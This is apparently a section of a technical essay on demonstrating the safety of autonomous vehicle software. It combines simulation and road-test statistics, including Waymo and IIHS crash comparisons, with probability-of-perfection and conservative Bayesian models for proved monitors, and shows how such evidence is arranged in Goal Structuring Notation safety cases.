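Suppose a child runs out in one real demand in 10,000, but in half of the simulated demands. Each collision with a child then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. If 10,000 simulated demands produce 50 such collisions and no others, the estimated probability of a collision per demand is 50/5,000 divided by 10,000, or one in a million. Random driving would take about 50 million demands to produce 50 collisions.

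This method shifts effort from driving to measuring the operational profile. If a child actually runs out in one demand in 2,000, the estimate is five times too low, and more simulation will not reveal the error. The distribution *g* must also include every situation in which the shuttle can fail. If the simulator contains no grey bollards, failures to detect them are missing from the estimate.

The simulated shuttle must also fail about as often as the real one would. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that can estimate crash rates per mile, which simulators built around a fixed list of scenarios struggle to do. In about 6,000 runs, the open-source driving program Autoware Universe crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the average human rate. The simulator gave the planner a correct list of surrounding objects, so the result is evidence about planning and excludes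 crashes that perception errors would cause.

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check on a simulator's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces real conditions. The simulator passes if its estimate of the pfs differs from the road estimate by less than a tolerance ε, with confidence of at least 1 − α. In their invented example, the failure is a near miss, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%. The vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The calculated confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. With twice as many simulated scenarios and a slightly higher near-miss rate, the confidence rises to 91%, which is still too low. The simulator passes only after the engineers improve it and the simulated rate rises to 2.9%.

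The 500 road scenarios account for about six-sevenths of the variance in the first comparison, so running the simulator for longer could hardly reduce it. After the simulator passes the check, 50,000 further runs give a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for its near-miss rate. The rate on the road could still be a percentage point higher or lower without contradicting the check.

Crashes are much rarer than near misses, which makes the comparison weaker. A few hundred road scenarios will usually contain no crash, so a simulator that also produces none will appear to agree with them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator also needs evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development. They add that similar failure rates can come from very different failures.

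### What driverless fleets have shown

By late 2026, Waymo had enough driverless mileage to answer some of these questions from real crashes. Its public data page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for an estimated 32% that people never report.

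The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), also accounts for the time of day and covers 127 million driverless Waymo miles up to September 2025. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) announced research on time and location that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* had accepted. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving late at night and in dense areas. Humans driving at the same times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall human average, so comparing Waymo with that average would understate its advantage.

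| Outcome | Waymo crashes to June 2026 | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference, Waymo | Difference and 95% interval, Scanlon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | −82% | −82% (−77% to −88%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | −82% | −86% (−80% to −93%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | About 58 | −95% | −90% (−78% to −100%) |

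These figures establish that Waymo's cars had fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers would have had in the cities studied. The size of the reduction varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

The overall reduction in serious injuries is also too large to be chance, but the results for single cities are less certain. Los Angeles and Atlanta both show a 100% reduction because neither had a serious-injury crash. Waymo's cars drove 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, which gives a zero-failure bound of 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. They drove only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where the bound of 0.35 is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta results therefore do not yet show that Waymo's cars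 have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

The IIHS study is an independent check that uses a different method. Teoh and colleagues counted only incidents that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they found 64 Waymo crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas (rate ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own result.

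The size of Waymo's advantage still depends on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure covers the wider urban area, and unlike Waymo's, it does not correct for unreported crashes or give extra weight to busy districts. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below its own benchmark and 76% below theirs, although the two comparisons also cover different periods and define a Waymo injury crash differently.

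A baseline of average drivers also includes people who are drunk or distracted, and many older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises insurance data from 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than those of all drivers and 90% lower than those of drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Another complication is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were at risk of injury. This does not explain the reduction in airbag deployments, because the airbags in a Waymo car work whether or not anyone is inside.

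Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Waymo was the only operator that published enough mileage for them to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it covers every company that reports crashes but cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. In Austin, the IIHS data contained two Waymo crashes in a little over half a million miles, a rate 3% above the human one. Two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo's injury crash rate there was 84% below its benchmark.

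The data do not yet support a claim about fatalities. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied, which gives a zero-failure bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the Waymo record was compatible with a rate almost three times the human one.

At that human rate, one would expect about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet would need to have at most one to be statistically significantly safer at the usual 95% level. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category and does not yet report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It points to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the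 driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. How far this supports a claim about deaths on real roads depends on the simulator's fidelity.

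## Probability models that combine a proof with test results

Road mileage does not yet support a claim about fatal crashes, so an operator who also has a proof will want to use it as evidence. But a theorem has no failure rate, so assessors have to turn it into a probability before they can combine it with a test log. They usually choose the probability of perfection, which Rushby's ranking of hazards should help them set.

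### From a proof to a failure rate

Perfect software never fails, so only imperfect software can fail on a demand:

P(fails) = P(imperfect) × P(fails | imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect).

The inequality holds because the second factor cannot exceed 1. If an assessor is 99% sure that the shuttle's monitor is perfect, the chance that it fails on the next demand is at most one in 100. That is a weak claim about a single demand, but Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in a study of safety systems that have a backup, point out that the chance of getting through a period of any length without a failure is at least the probability of perfection. The monitor therefore has at least a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 demands without a failure, whereas software with a pfd of exactly one in 100 would almost certainly fail at least once.

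*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) defines a perfect program as one that never has a critical failure, the kind that the safety case has to rule out. Such a program may still break some detailed requirement. A valid proof is only evidence of perfection, because the specification may be wrong. The probability that a program is perfect therefore has to allow for everything that could be wrong with the proof or lie outside it.

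A finished program either is perfect or isn't, so Littlewood and Rushby define its probability of imperfection by imagining that it was drawn at random from all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same task. The probability is the share of those programs that contain a critical fault. Nobody can carry out this experiment, so in practice the figure is an assessor's judgement.

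### Why engineers cannot multiply two failure rates

A limit of one in 100 is too weak for most safety cases, but it is useful when the software backs up another system. In some protection systems, including the one at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, either of two channels can shut the reactor down, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. If each channel had a pfd of one in 1,000, the system's pfd would be one in a million only if the channels failed independently.

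That would be correct only if the channels failed independently. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Knight and Leveson in 1986 and by Eckhardt, Caglayan and others in 1991, which compared programs that different people wrote for the same task. These experiments, together with theoretical work from the 1980s, showed that engineers cannot assume independence.

The theoretical explanation is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of these and no others. Each program then has a pfd of one in 1,000. On a difficult demand, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100, so the pair has a pfd of one in 10,000. Adding the second program reduces the pfd by a factor of 10, whereas it would fall by a factor of 1,000 if the programs failed independently. In general, the pfd of the pair is the product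 of the two pfds plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both programs. In this example, the covariance is 99 times as large as the product. Engineers seldom know the covariance for real systems.

A second program can still be well worth having. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight control systems that use diverse software have apparently had no critical failures. This experience shows that diversity can work, but not how much it will add to a particular system that has not yet entered service.

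### Pairing a reliable channel with a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by describing the two channels differently. Channel A is complex and certain to contain faults, so engineers measure its pfd, *pA*, by testing. Channel B is simple enough for a proof, and *pB* is the probability that it is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

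P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
= *pA* × *pB*.

The last step would be wrong if both probabilities were failure rates. If an engineer learns that B has failed on a particular demand, that demand is probably difficult, and A is more likely to fail on it too. But learning only that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about the next demand, so once *pA* is known, the chance that A fails on that demand is still *pA*. The bound also covers the worst kind of imperfection, in which B fails on exactly the demands that A fails on.

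If A has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 1,000 and there is a one in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the bound on the system's pfd is one in 100,000. Demonstrating that figure at 95% confidence by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 failure-free demands, compared with about 3,000 to demonstrate A's pfd alone.

### The doubt that both channels share

The derivation treats *pA* and *pB* as known numbers. In practice, an assessor is unsure of both, and the two doubts may be linked. If A fails in testing because the engineers misunderstood the reactor's requirements, the proof of B may rest on the same misunderstanding. Multiplying the assessor's average estimates of *pA* and *pB* would then give too low a figure.

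Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* that something is wrong with both channels at once, such as a shared requirement or sensor. In that case they assume the worst, that the system is certain to fail. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *pA* × *pB*.

If *C* is one in 10,000 and the other figures are as before, the result is 0.0001 + 0.00001, or about 1.1 in 10,000. The common doubt accounts for about 91% of this total. A much better proof that reduced *pB* from one in 100 to one in 10,000 would lower the total by only 9%. Littlewood and Rushby use a smaller *C* in their example, one in 100,000, and get about 2 in 100,000, half of which is still common doubt.

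A much smaller *C* is hard to justify. British assessors commonly reject any claim below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for a whole system, and Littlewood and Rushby interpret these limits as an allowance for doubts that can never be fully removed. They suggest the result may mean that claims of extreme reliability deserve scepticism, or that their method is too crude, because *C* has to cover both real common faults and any link between the assessor's beliefs.

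Researchers disagree about how much *C* has to cover. Littlewood and Rushby argue that once *C* accounts for common faults, nothing else should link the two estimates, since a demand that is difficult for A is no reason to doubt a proof that covers all demands. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, wrote that a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult and so reduce an assessor's belief in B. If a failure does have this effect, *C* must be larger.

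An alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo makes no assumption about the link. If an assessor is 95% confident that *pA* is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that *pB* is, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below one in 100 million. The bound on the pfd is the product of the bounds on *pA* and *pB*, and the remaining 15% doubt is the sum of the 5% and 10% doubts about them. The result does not give an overall probability of failure, because the pfd could take any value within that 15%.

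### Monitors, and what they depend on

A reactor has a safe state that either channel can bring about. Many other systems have to keep operating, so a simple monitor watches a complex main channel and raises an alarm when it breaks a safety rule. Littlewood and Rushby extend their bound to this design:

rate of undetected failures ≤ *M* + *F* × *pB*.

Here *F* is the failure rate of the main channel, *pB* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures caused by anything the channel and monitor share. Even a one in 1,000 chance of imperfection reduces the second term a thousandfold.

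A monitor also introduces the risk of false alarms, which only it can cause. If false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby estimate that the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one. A false alarm from the shuttle's monitor would trigger full braking, which could injure a standing passenger, so its designers cannot ignore this risk.

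A monitor can also do harm while working as specified. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, software treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Proving that the monitor met its specification would not have prevented this, because the specified rule was a poor indicator of a data fault.

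Littlewood and Rushby conclude that reliability, not perfection, is the right measure of how well a monitored condition matches the event behind it, because the match is better on some demands than on others. By this reasoning, the shuttle's monitor can be possibly perfect as a program that brakes for reported obstacles, but the complete path from camera to brakes cannot. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) similarly models a vehicle's safety monitor as a classifier whose failure probability has a minimum above zero, partly because leading pedestrian detectors have continued to make mistakes in every large evaluation.

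The shuttle's planner and monitor share perception, so perception errors belong in *M*. Suppose the planner fails to brake for a correctly reported obstacle on one demand in 1,000, and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The product of these probabilities is one in a million. If perception misses the obstacle on one demand in 10,000, *M* is 100 times as large as the product, and a better proof of the monitor would make almost no difference. Giving the monitor its own distance sensor and a simple rule that involves no learning would help more, because the two channels would share less.

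### Conservative Bayesian inference

The two-channel bound combines a proof of one component with tests of another. Engineers may also have a proof and tests of the same component. Bayesian inference can combine the two, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pfd before testing starts. Few assessors could defend such a distribution, and when tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

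Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only part of a prior distribution. Suppose the proof gives an assessor confidence θ that the monitor is perfect, the assessor has no further opinion, and the claim is that the pfd is at most *p*. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could lie anywhere, so CBI places it where it most weakens support for the claim. This is just above *p*, where the claim is false but testing is least likely to expose it. A pfd below *p* would make the claim true, and a run of successful tests would soon rule out a pfd far above *p*.

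A perfect monitor passes *n* tests with certainty, and one with a pfd just above *p* passes them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with the assessor's belief is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

For a pfd of at most one in 1,000, the number of failure-free demands required for 95% confidence varies greatly with θ.

| Prior confidence in perfection (θ) | Failure-free demands required |
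|---|---|
| 10% | 5,140 |
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 80% | 1,558 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical zero-failure bound requires 2,995 demands regardless of prior belief, and its 95% confidence describes the test method. The Bayesian calculation requires only 747, but its 95% is the probability that this monitor meets the claim, for an assessor who started with 90% confidence that the monitor is perfect. An assessor who doesn't accept the 90% has no reason to accept the result. If the monitor fails even once, it is not perfect, and the worst-case confidence drops to zero.

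Testing does not necessarily strengthen the belief in perfection itself. For that claim, the worst place for the remaining probability is a pfd just above zero, and a program with such a pfd would pass practically any number of tests. Zhao and colleagues found that in the worst case even an infinite run of successes adds no confidence in perfection. They therefore propose "quasi-perfection", a pfd below some small ε that makes no practical difference over the system's lifetime. For a reactor protection system that faces about two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of one in 10,000 would give a 99% chance of no failure at all. The two-channel bound becomes

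P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − *pB*) + *pA* × *pB*,

where *pB* is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. The extra term makes the bound slightly weaker at first. In return, successful tests can reduce *pB*, and for some combinations of values the final result is better.

### Credit for prior evidence in road testing

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a prior belief about an engineering goal, because nobody expects a whole vehicle to be perfect. The goal is a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as humans. Kalra and Paddock's classical calculation requires 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million,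 so conservative inference can require more testing than the classical method or less. No mileage can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower fatality rates.

The advantage disappears after one fatality. Supporting a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles then takes 3.9 billion miles of driving, even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion in a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand.

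*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a move to a new city or a new software version. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million fatality-free miles in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the cars are no less safe in the second city, they need no further miles there. If the assessor is 99% confident, they need about 19 million, and if 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the first city required, because the 90% belief in the engineering goal applied only to that city. Extra miles in the first city can increase the requirement for the second, because an extraordinarily good record could mean that the first city was unusually safe and the second is not.

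Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different measure. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and using one in place of the other produces optimistic results.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, by Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), makes a similar calculation from proofs that a neural network is locally robust. If the proved regions around the example images cover all but a fraction ε of the inputs the network will receive in use, its error rate is at most ε. The assessor chooses θ to reflect confidence in the assumptions, for example that the verifier is sound and that every image in a region really has the same label. Failure-free operation can raise that confidence through CBI.

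The logic is sound, but the illustration uses a single input, distributed uniformly along a line. Almost all camera images would fall outside the proved regions, so ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be almost uninformative. In this framework, perfection also means something different for a network than for a conventional program. People may label the same image differently, which leaves an error that no network can remove. A "possibly perfect" network is therefore one that has reached this minimum error, which may not be zero.

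### How a proof earns its prior confidence

All these results depend on θ. In the table above, raising θ from 80% to 90% halves the number of tests needed, and at 95% the claim needs no tests and rests entirely on the assessor's opinion. But the mathematics does not determine how much confidence a given proof deserves.

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with past systems that were similar and that engineers had proved free of safety faults in a similar way. The assessor would find what share of them turned out to be free of such faults after long operation, then reduce that share somewhat to allow for weaknesses in the data.

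Estimating the probability of imperfection from past programs would require a large sample. If every program in a random sample were free of faults, the zero-failure bound would apply to programs instead of demands. We would need 29 fault-free programs to be 95% confident that at least 90% of such programs are perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a well-verified channel, though they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Supporting those figures with the same confidence would take between about 300 and 30,000 fault-free programs, each used enough for any fault to have shown itself.

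Of the four verified programs discussed earlier, Verdi, Chapar and CompCert had faults outside their proved parts that affected the running program, and only IronFleet did not. Four programs are weak evidence, the shuttle's monitor is far smaller than any of them, and many of their faults might not count as critical failures in a safety case. But an assessor who sets θ at 90% still needs to explain why the monitor should do better, for instance because testers have checked the small amount of unproved code around it. If those tests helped to set θ, the assessor cannot count them again in *n*.

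Aircraft software has a better record. Littlewood and Rushby argue that traditional certification is best seen as collecting evidence of perfection, and that the service history of the most critical software supports very low probabilities of imperfection. That history reflects reviews, tests and strict development rules, so it doesn't show how much confidence a proof alone would justify. It is also just as consistent with quasi-perfection. For autonomous vehicles, Zhao and colleagues in 2019 called how to support strong enough prior beliefs "an unsolved problem". The neural network study also lists justifying θ as an open challenge, though it adds that every safety case has to judge confidence somehow.

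### When a clean record lowers confidence

The formulas so far assume that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt this assumption. In its model, a failure may make failure on the next test more likely, and successes may cluster in the same way. The assessor states a probability φ that such clustering exists.

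Even a small φ can have a large effect. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, with 100,000 failure-free tests, a φ of 0.35% raises the 99% confidence limit on the pfd from about 5 in 100,000 to one in 10. A small φ can also mean that further successful tests reduce confidence. Suppose that an assessor believes the pfd is probably below one in 100,000 but rules out perfection. As successful tests accumulate, confidence that the pfd is below one in 10,000 first rises and then falls, because a program with a pfd above zero becomes less likely to have passed so many independent tests. Eventually the better explanation is that the tests were all easy in the same way, or that the test oracle was missing failures. In Littlewood and Wright's probability network for two-legged arguments, good results can also reduce confidence.

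The possibility of perfection prevents this decline, because a perfect program remains a good explanation for any number of successes. This gives a proof a second use, but confidence still has a ceiling. For a limit of *p* on the pfd, the worst-case confidence approaches

θ / (θ + (1 − *p*)φ).

With θ at 90% and *p* at one in 1,000, a φ of 1% allows confidence to approach 98.9%. If φ is 5%, confidence can never reach 95%, so neither the 747 tests in the earlier example nor a million would be enough. Better evidence that the tests are independent and the oracle is sound would raise this limit. Surprisingly, a few failures can also help when perfection is ruled out, because they show that the tests were not all easy, although many more successes are then needed to restore confidence.

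### Records that leave out the kind of failure

A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. Many logs record that a failure occurred but not which type. Salako and Muhammad calculated how this omission affects conservative inference for a monitor that an assessor is 90% confident meets a very strict accuracy target.

Treating the two kinds of failure as one makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can matter a great deal after a single failure. In the paper's example, the monitor fails after about 900 billion successful decisions. Restoring 95% confidence would then take about 10 trillion more successes if the calculation distinguishes the two kinds of failure, roughly 1,000 times as many as if it combines them. That figure assumes that each kind of failure has some minimum probability. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the total, no number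 of further successes is enough, because a good monitor might almost never make the kind of mistake observed, which makes that mistake strong evidence that the monitor is bad.

CBI gives the worst case only for the evidence and model the assessor supplies. An assessor with a coarse log may therefore apply CBI correctly and still reach an optimistic conclusion. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and using the lowest value.

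A better log would avoid the problem, but it can be hard to make. If the shuttle brakes and no collision follows, someone has to work out whether it would have hit something had it not braked. That usually means reconstructing the scene in a simulator, and an error in the reconstruction can cause a correct intervention to be recorded as a failure, or the reverse. Salako and Muhammad's model assumes these labels are correct.

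## How combined arguments are written in Goal Structuring Notation

Each probability model in the previous section assumes a particular relationship between a proof and a set of tests, and the GSN diagram in a safety case has to show it. Engineers can put the proof and the tests under separate goals, attach both to one goal, or use the tests to justify the proof's assumptions.

### Separate goals

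The shuttle's diagram has separate goals for the proof and the road tests. In *Combining Software Evidence*, Weaver, Despotou and colleagues distinguish two ways in which several items can support a goal. In linked support, each item covers a different part of the goal, and the argument fails if any one is missing. In convergent support, each item independently covers the whole goal. Weaver and colleagues advise against mixing the two in one step, because readers then cannot tell which items depend on each other.

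The shuttle's diagram does mix them. The road-test goal covers every kind of collision, though too weakly, while the proof covers only stationary obstacles that perception has reported. A linked version would have three goals:

- The shuttle stops short of a stationary obstacle whenever perception reports it correctly and in time.
- Perception fails to do so on no more than a stated fraction of demands.
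- Collisions with moving obstacles are no more frequent than a stated rate.

This version shows that the rate of missed obstacles needs its own evidence. An engineer who draws it claims that the three goals cover every hazard. If they leave one out, such as a passenger falling during hard braking, nothing in the diagram shows that it is missing.

*Software Safety Arguments* (Weaver, McDermid and Kelly) offers a pattern for dividing up the evidence. A software hazard is acceptable if it cannot occur, if it is improbable enough, or if something detects and handles it. For example, static analysis might show that a late output cannot occur. Tests, together with an analysis of the inputs the system will receive, might show that it is improbable. A watchdog timer might handle it, provided that late outputs are rare enough for the system to tolerate. For the hazard that the shuttle's planner fails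 to brake for a reported obstacle, the monitor's proof belongs under "handled" and the planner's test results under "improbable".

### Two supports for one goal

Engineers can also attach a proof and a test report to the same goal. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues give the example of an industrial press, where the goal is that, past a certain point, the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails. A fault tree, which traces the combinations of failures that could cause an accident, supports this goal alongside tests aimed at the same hazard. For the shuttle, the proof file and a report of monitor tests could both support the goal that the monitor commands full braking.

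In a two-legged argument, the engineer may mean that either leg would be enough alone or that the goal needs both, but the two versions look the same in GSN. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) stresses that several support links from one goal are indivisible, so a reader cannot assume that the goal would still be supported if one were removed.

The layout also doesn't show what the legs have in common. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly recommend at least two independent items of evidence for every safety-critical goal. They prefer methods with different underlying theories, such as static analysis and testing, to two versions of the same method. But even different methods are not independent if they use the same incorrect data. For example, tests generated from the monitor's formal specification, as Rushby recommends, are a good check on the code.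 But if the stopping-distance formula is wrong, the proof will succeed and the tests will pass even though the monitor brakes too late. A track test that records whether the shuttle stops before a barrier does not depend on the formula.

### Tests that justify a proof's assumptions

The third layout places tests under the assumptions of a proof. The assumption symbol in GSN marks a statement without support, so an engineer who has evidence for an assumption must redraw it as a goal or attach a separate confidence argument. The layout works well when the assumption is about a measured quantity with a margin. If the shuttle's brakes produce a deceleration of at least 3.8 metres per second squared in every trial, including on wet roads, the assumed figure of 3 is reasonable.

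Tests can't establish the assumption that perception reports every obstacle. They can only support a claim about how often it misses one. After 3,000 demands without a missed obstacle, the zero-failure bound on the miss rate is one in 1,000. The engineer then has to restate the goal above the assumption, that the shuttle stops short of any stationary obstacle, as a claim about a fraction of demands. Leaving the original wording in the diagram makes the theorem appear to cover the whole path from camera to brakes.

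### The York patterns for autonomous systems

The University of York has published GSN patterns that apply these ideas to learning systems. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component, from its safety requirements and training data to its deployment. In the verification stage, engineers can use tests, formal verification or both to support the claim that the model meets its safety requirements. The tests must use data that the developers kept separate from the training data. Engineers who use formal verification must justify the properties and assumptions, since a proof of the wrong property would not show that the model meets the requirement.

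SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, including its operating context, hazardous scenarios, design and verification. It relies on AMLAS for the learned parts. The shuttle's perception network would therefore have an AMLAS argument based mainly on tests. The monitor contains no learned component, so its proof would support a safety requirement in the SACE argument. The patterns require engineers to state both sets of requirements, but someone still has to show that the miss rate in the AMLAS argument is low enough for the SACE argument.

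### Separating safety from confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed dividing the assurance case into two arguments. They criticised the practice of including anything that might bear on safety, which produced rambling diagrams whose gaps were hard to find. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must help to show how the design controls a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting those claims and their evidence. For example, "The brakes deliver 3 metres per second squared" belongs in the safety argument, and "the technicians calibrated the brake-test instruments" belongs in the confidence argument.

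Assurance claim points connect the two. A claim point is a small black square on the safety diagram, with a label that identifies the relevant part of the confidence argument. It can mark any of three kinds of assertion:

- an inference, that the lower goals are enough to support the upper one;
- a context or assumption, that it is right for this argument;
- a solution, that the evidence supports the goal.

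For each assertion, the confidence argument gives reasons to believe it, evidence that the engineers have looked for gaps in their knowledge, and reasons why the remaining gaps are tolerable. A gap is tolerable if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or if the safety argument does not depend much on the point. In an insulin pump example, one gap is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. Hawkins and colleagues tolerate this gap because nobody has reported such a fault and tests of the pump itself would reveal an incorrect document.

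Such detail could continue indefinitely, so they allow the engineers of a large system to concentrate on the assertions that matter most for reducing risk. They also keep the judgements qualitative and leave numerical estimates of confidence to those who find them useful.

The pattern distinguishes the trustworthiness of evidence (freedom from flaws) from its appropriateness (relevance to the goal). A proof is untrustworthy if the theorem prover is unsound, and inappropriate if the specification is wrong, even if the prover is sound.

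### A confidence argument for the monitor's proof

The shuttle's engineers might write the following confidence argument. The first and third rows belong to the claim point on the proof file, and the other two belong to claim points on assumptions.

| Assertion | Reasons to believe it | Remaining doubt | Is the doubt tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification describes what the monitor must do | Its assumptions are consistent, expected consequences follow from it, and a second proof shows that the shuttle can still complete its loop | The stopping-distance formula may leave out something, such as a slope | Yes, because the shuttle stopped with room to spare in track tests on the steepest slope |
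| The program on the shuttle matches the model | The proof covers the program code, and tests generated from the specification passed on the shuttle's own processor, including inputs that are "not a number" | The compiler or processor may have a fault that these tests missed | Yes, because the fault would have to affect only untested inputs |
| The proof tool gave a correct result | An independent program checked the proof, and the tool rejected several deliberately faulty monitors | Both programs may share an error | Yes, because the tests on the processor would probably expose a seriously faulty monitor |
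| Perception reports every obstacle in time | It missed none in 3,000 demands | The miss rate may be close to one in 1,000 overall and higher in dull light | No, because misses probably do occur and each one could cause a collision |

The third row includes deliberately faulty monitors to catch bugs like the one Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet's build script, which could report any program as verified.

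The argument fails in the fourth row. Hawkins and colleagues list four kinds of remedy. The engineers could change the design by giving the monitor its own distance sensor, or change the operation by keeping the shuttle off the road in dull light. They could add an independent line of evidence to the safety argument, or collect more evidence about perception. More tests would lower the bound on the miss rate but could not justify the word "every", so the engineers would also have to reword the assertion.

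Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share a weakness. If the simulator uses the same braking figure as the proof, worn brakes would undermine both. The figure stays correct only if the shuttle is maintained after it enters service. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes a second kind of marker, the operational claim point, to link the safety argument to arguments about operation.

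### Turning a tool's output into an argument

A GSN diagram usually shows a proof as a single circle that refers to a file. In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai replace the circle with an argument that sets out the verification steps. Their method uses AutoCert, a tool that analyses source code, and AdvoCATE, a tool for building assurance cases.

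An engineer translates the informal claim into AutoCert's input language. AutoCert then works out properties that hold at particular points in the code and generates verification conditions, which are logical statements that together imply the claim. Automated theorem provers try to prove each condition. AutoCert records the results in a file, along with the axioms it used and links to the proofs. AdvoCATE copies this data into a GSN pattern that divides each requirement into narrower ones, down to the verification conditions, and places a proof beneath each condition. If AutoCert cannot break down a requirement, the pattern calls for a person to inspect the code instead.

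Denney and Pai applied this to the autopilot of the Swift, an unmanned aircraft. The claim was that during descent the software correctly computes the control value for the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft. A safety analysis had also identified this correctness requirement as a safety requirement. AdvoCATE called AutoCert from the goal containing the formal version of the claim, then attached the resulting argument beneath that goal.

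The expanded argument shows a reviewer which axioms the proof depends on. Denney and Pai note that engineers can assume an axiom, inspect it, or test it against an executable model, which is a small-scale use of the third layout. But most of the extra boxes describe logical steps that a machine has already checked. Rushby ranks a wrong formalisation as the greater danger, and the diagram can only show the informal and formal claims together for a person to compare.

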